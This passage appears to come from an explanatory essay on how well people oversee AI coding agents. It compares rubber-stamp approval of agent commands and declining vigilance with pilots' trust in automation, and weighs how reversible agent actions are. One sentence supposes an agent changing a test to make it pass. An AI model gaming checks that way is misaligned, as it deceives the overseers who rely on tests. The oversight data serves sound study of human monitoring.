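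These figures are weakened by the fact that Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude, rather than Claude correcting the user, so a session that went smoothly could have made its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value and month, which rules out some other explanations but not this one.

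Expertise does not protect people who stop reading what they approve. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Many requests are for harmless commands, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on a made-up project, and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

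Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing human approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also had little to lose because the project was not theirs, and developers working on their own code might refuse more often. Still, the decline over the session is consistent with the older research on vigilance that Bainbridge described, and with how little a person learns from a request when nearly all the previous ones were safe. The testers probably could have recognised the danger, so more training in what the commands do would not have helped much.

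The same users took more care over larger decisions, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Users can evaluate a plan before any work happens, and they see plans far less often than requests to run a command.

### How far the comparison with pilots holds

Ordinary work does little to correct wrong beliefs, both for the developers in METR's trial and for the pilots whose comfort with automation grew faster than their understanding of it. A pilot can land safely without finding out that he has misremembered a mode rule, and a developer who finishes a piece of code does not find out how long it would have taken without AI.

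However, the studies measured different things. Sarter and Woods asked pilots what the automation would do in a particular situation, and the system's rules determined the right answer. In the studies of AI users, participants mostly estimated how much the tool helped or how likely an answer was to be correct. A developer can greatly overestimate the time saved and still predict correctly whether the agent will change a test to make it pass.

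The pilots' machines also stayed largely the same, whereas an AI user's accurate belief can become outdated when the next model is released. The developers who thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet made them faster in early 2025 were wrong, but a developer who still avoided AI in 2026 because of the trial's result would probably have underestimated the newer models.

Mistakes usually do less harm in software than in flight. Developers can restore an earlier version of their code, and colleagues review most changes before anyone relies on them. In a sample of 998,481 actions that agents took through Anthropic's service for other companies' software, Claude classified only 0.8 percent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Users who understand an agent poorly can therefore learn by trial and error, which airline pilots cannot do with passengers aboard.

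But 0.8 percent of that sample is about 8,000 actions. Someone also has to notice a mistake before it can be undone, and reviewers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied were already taking longer to check each change. The analysts in Anthropic's trial would not have thought to undo the AI's choices that they mistook for their own.
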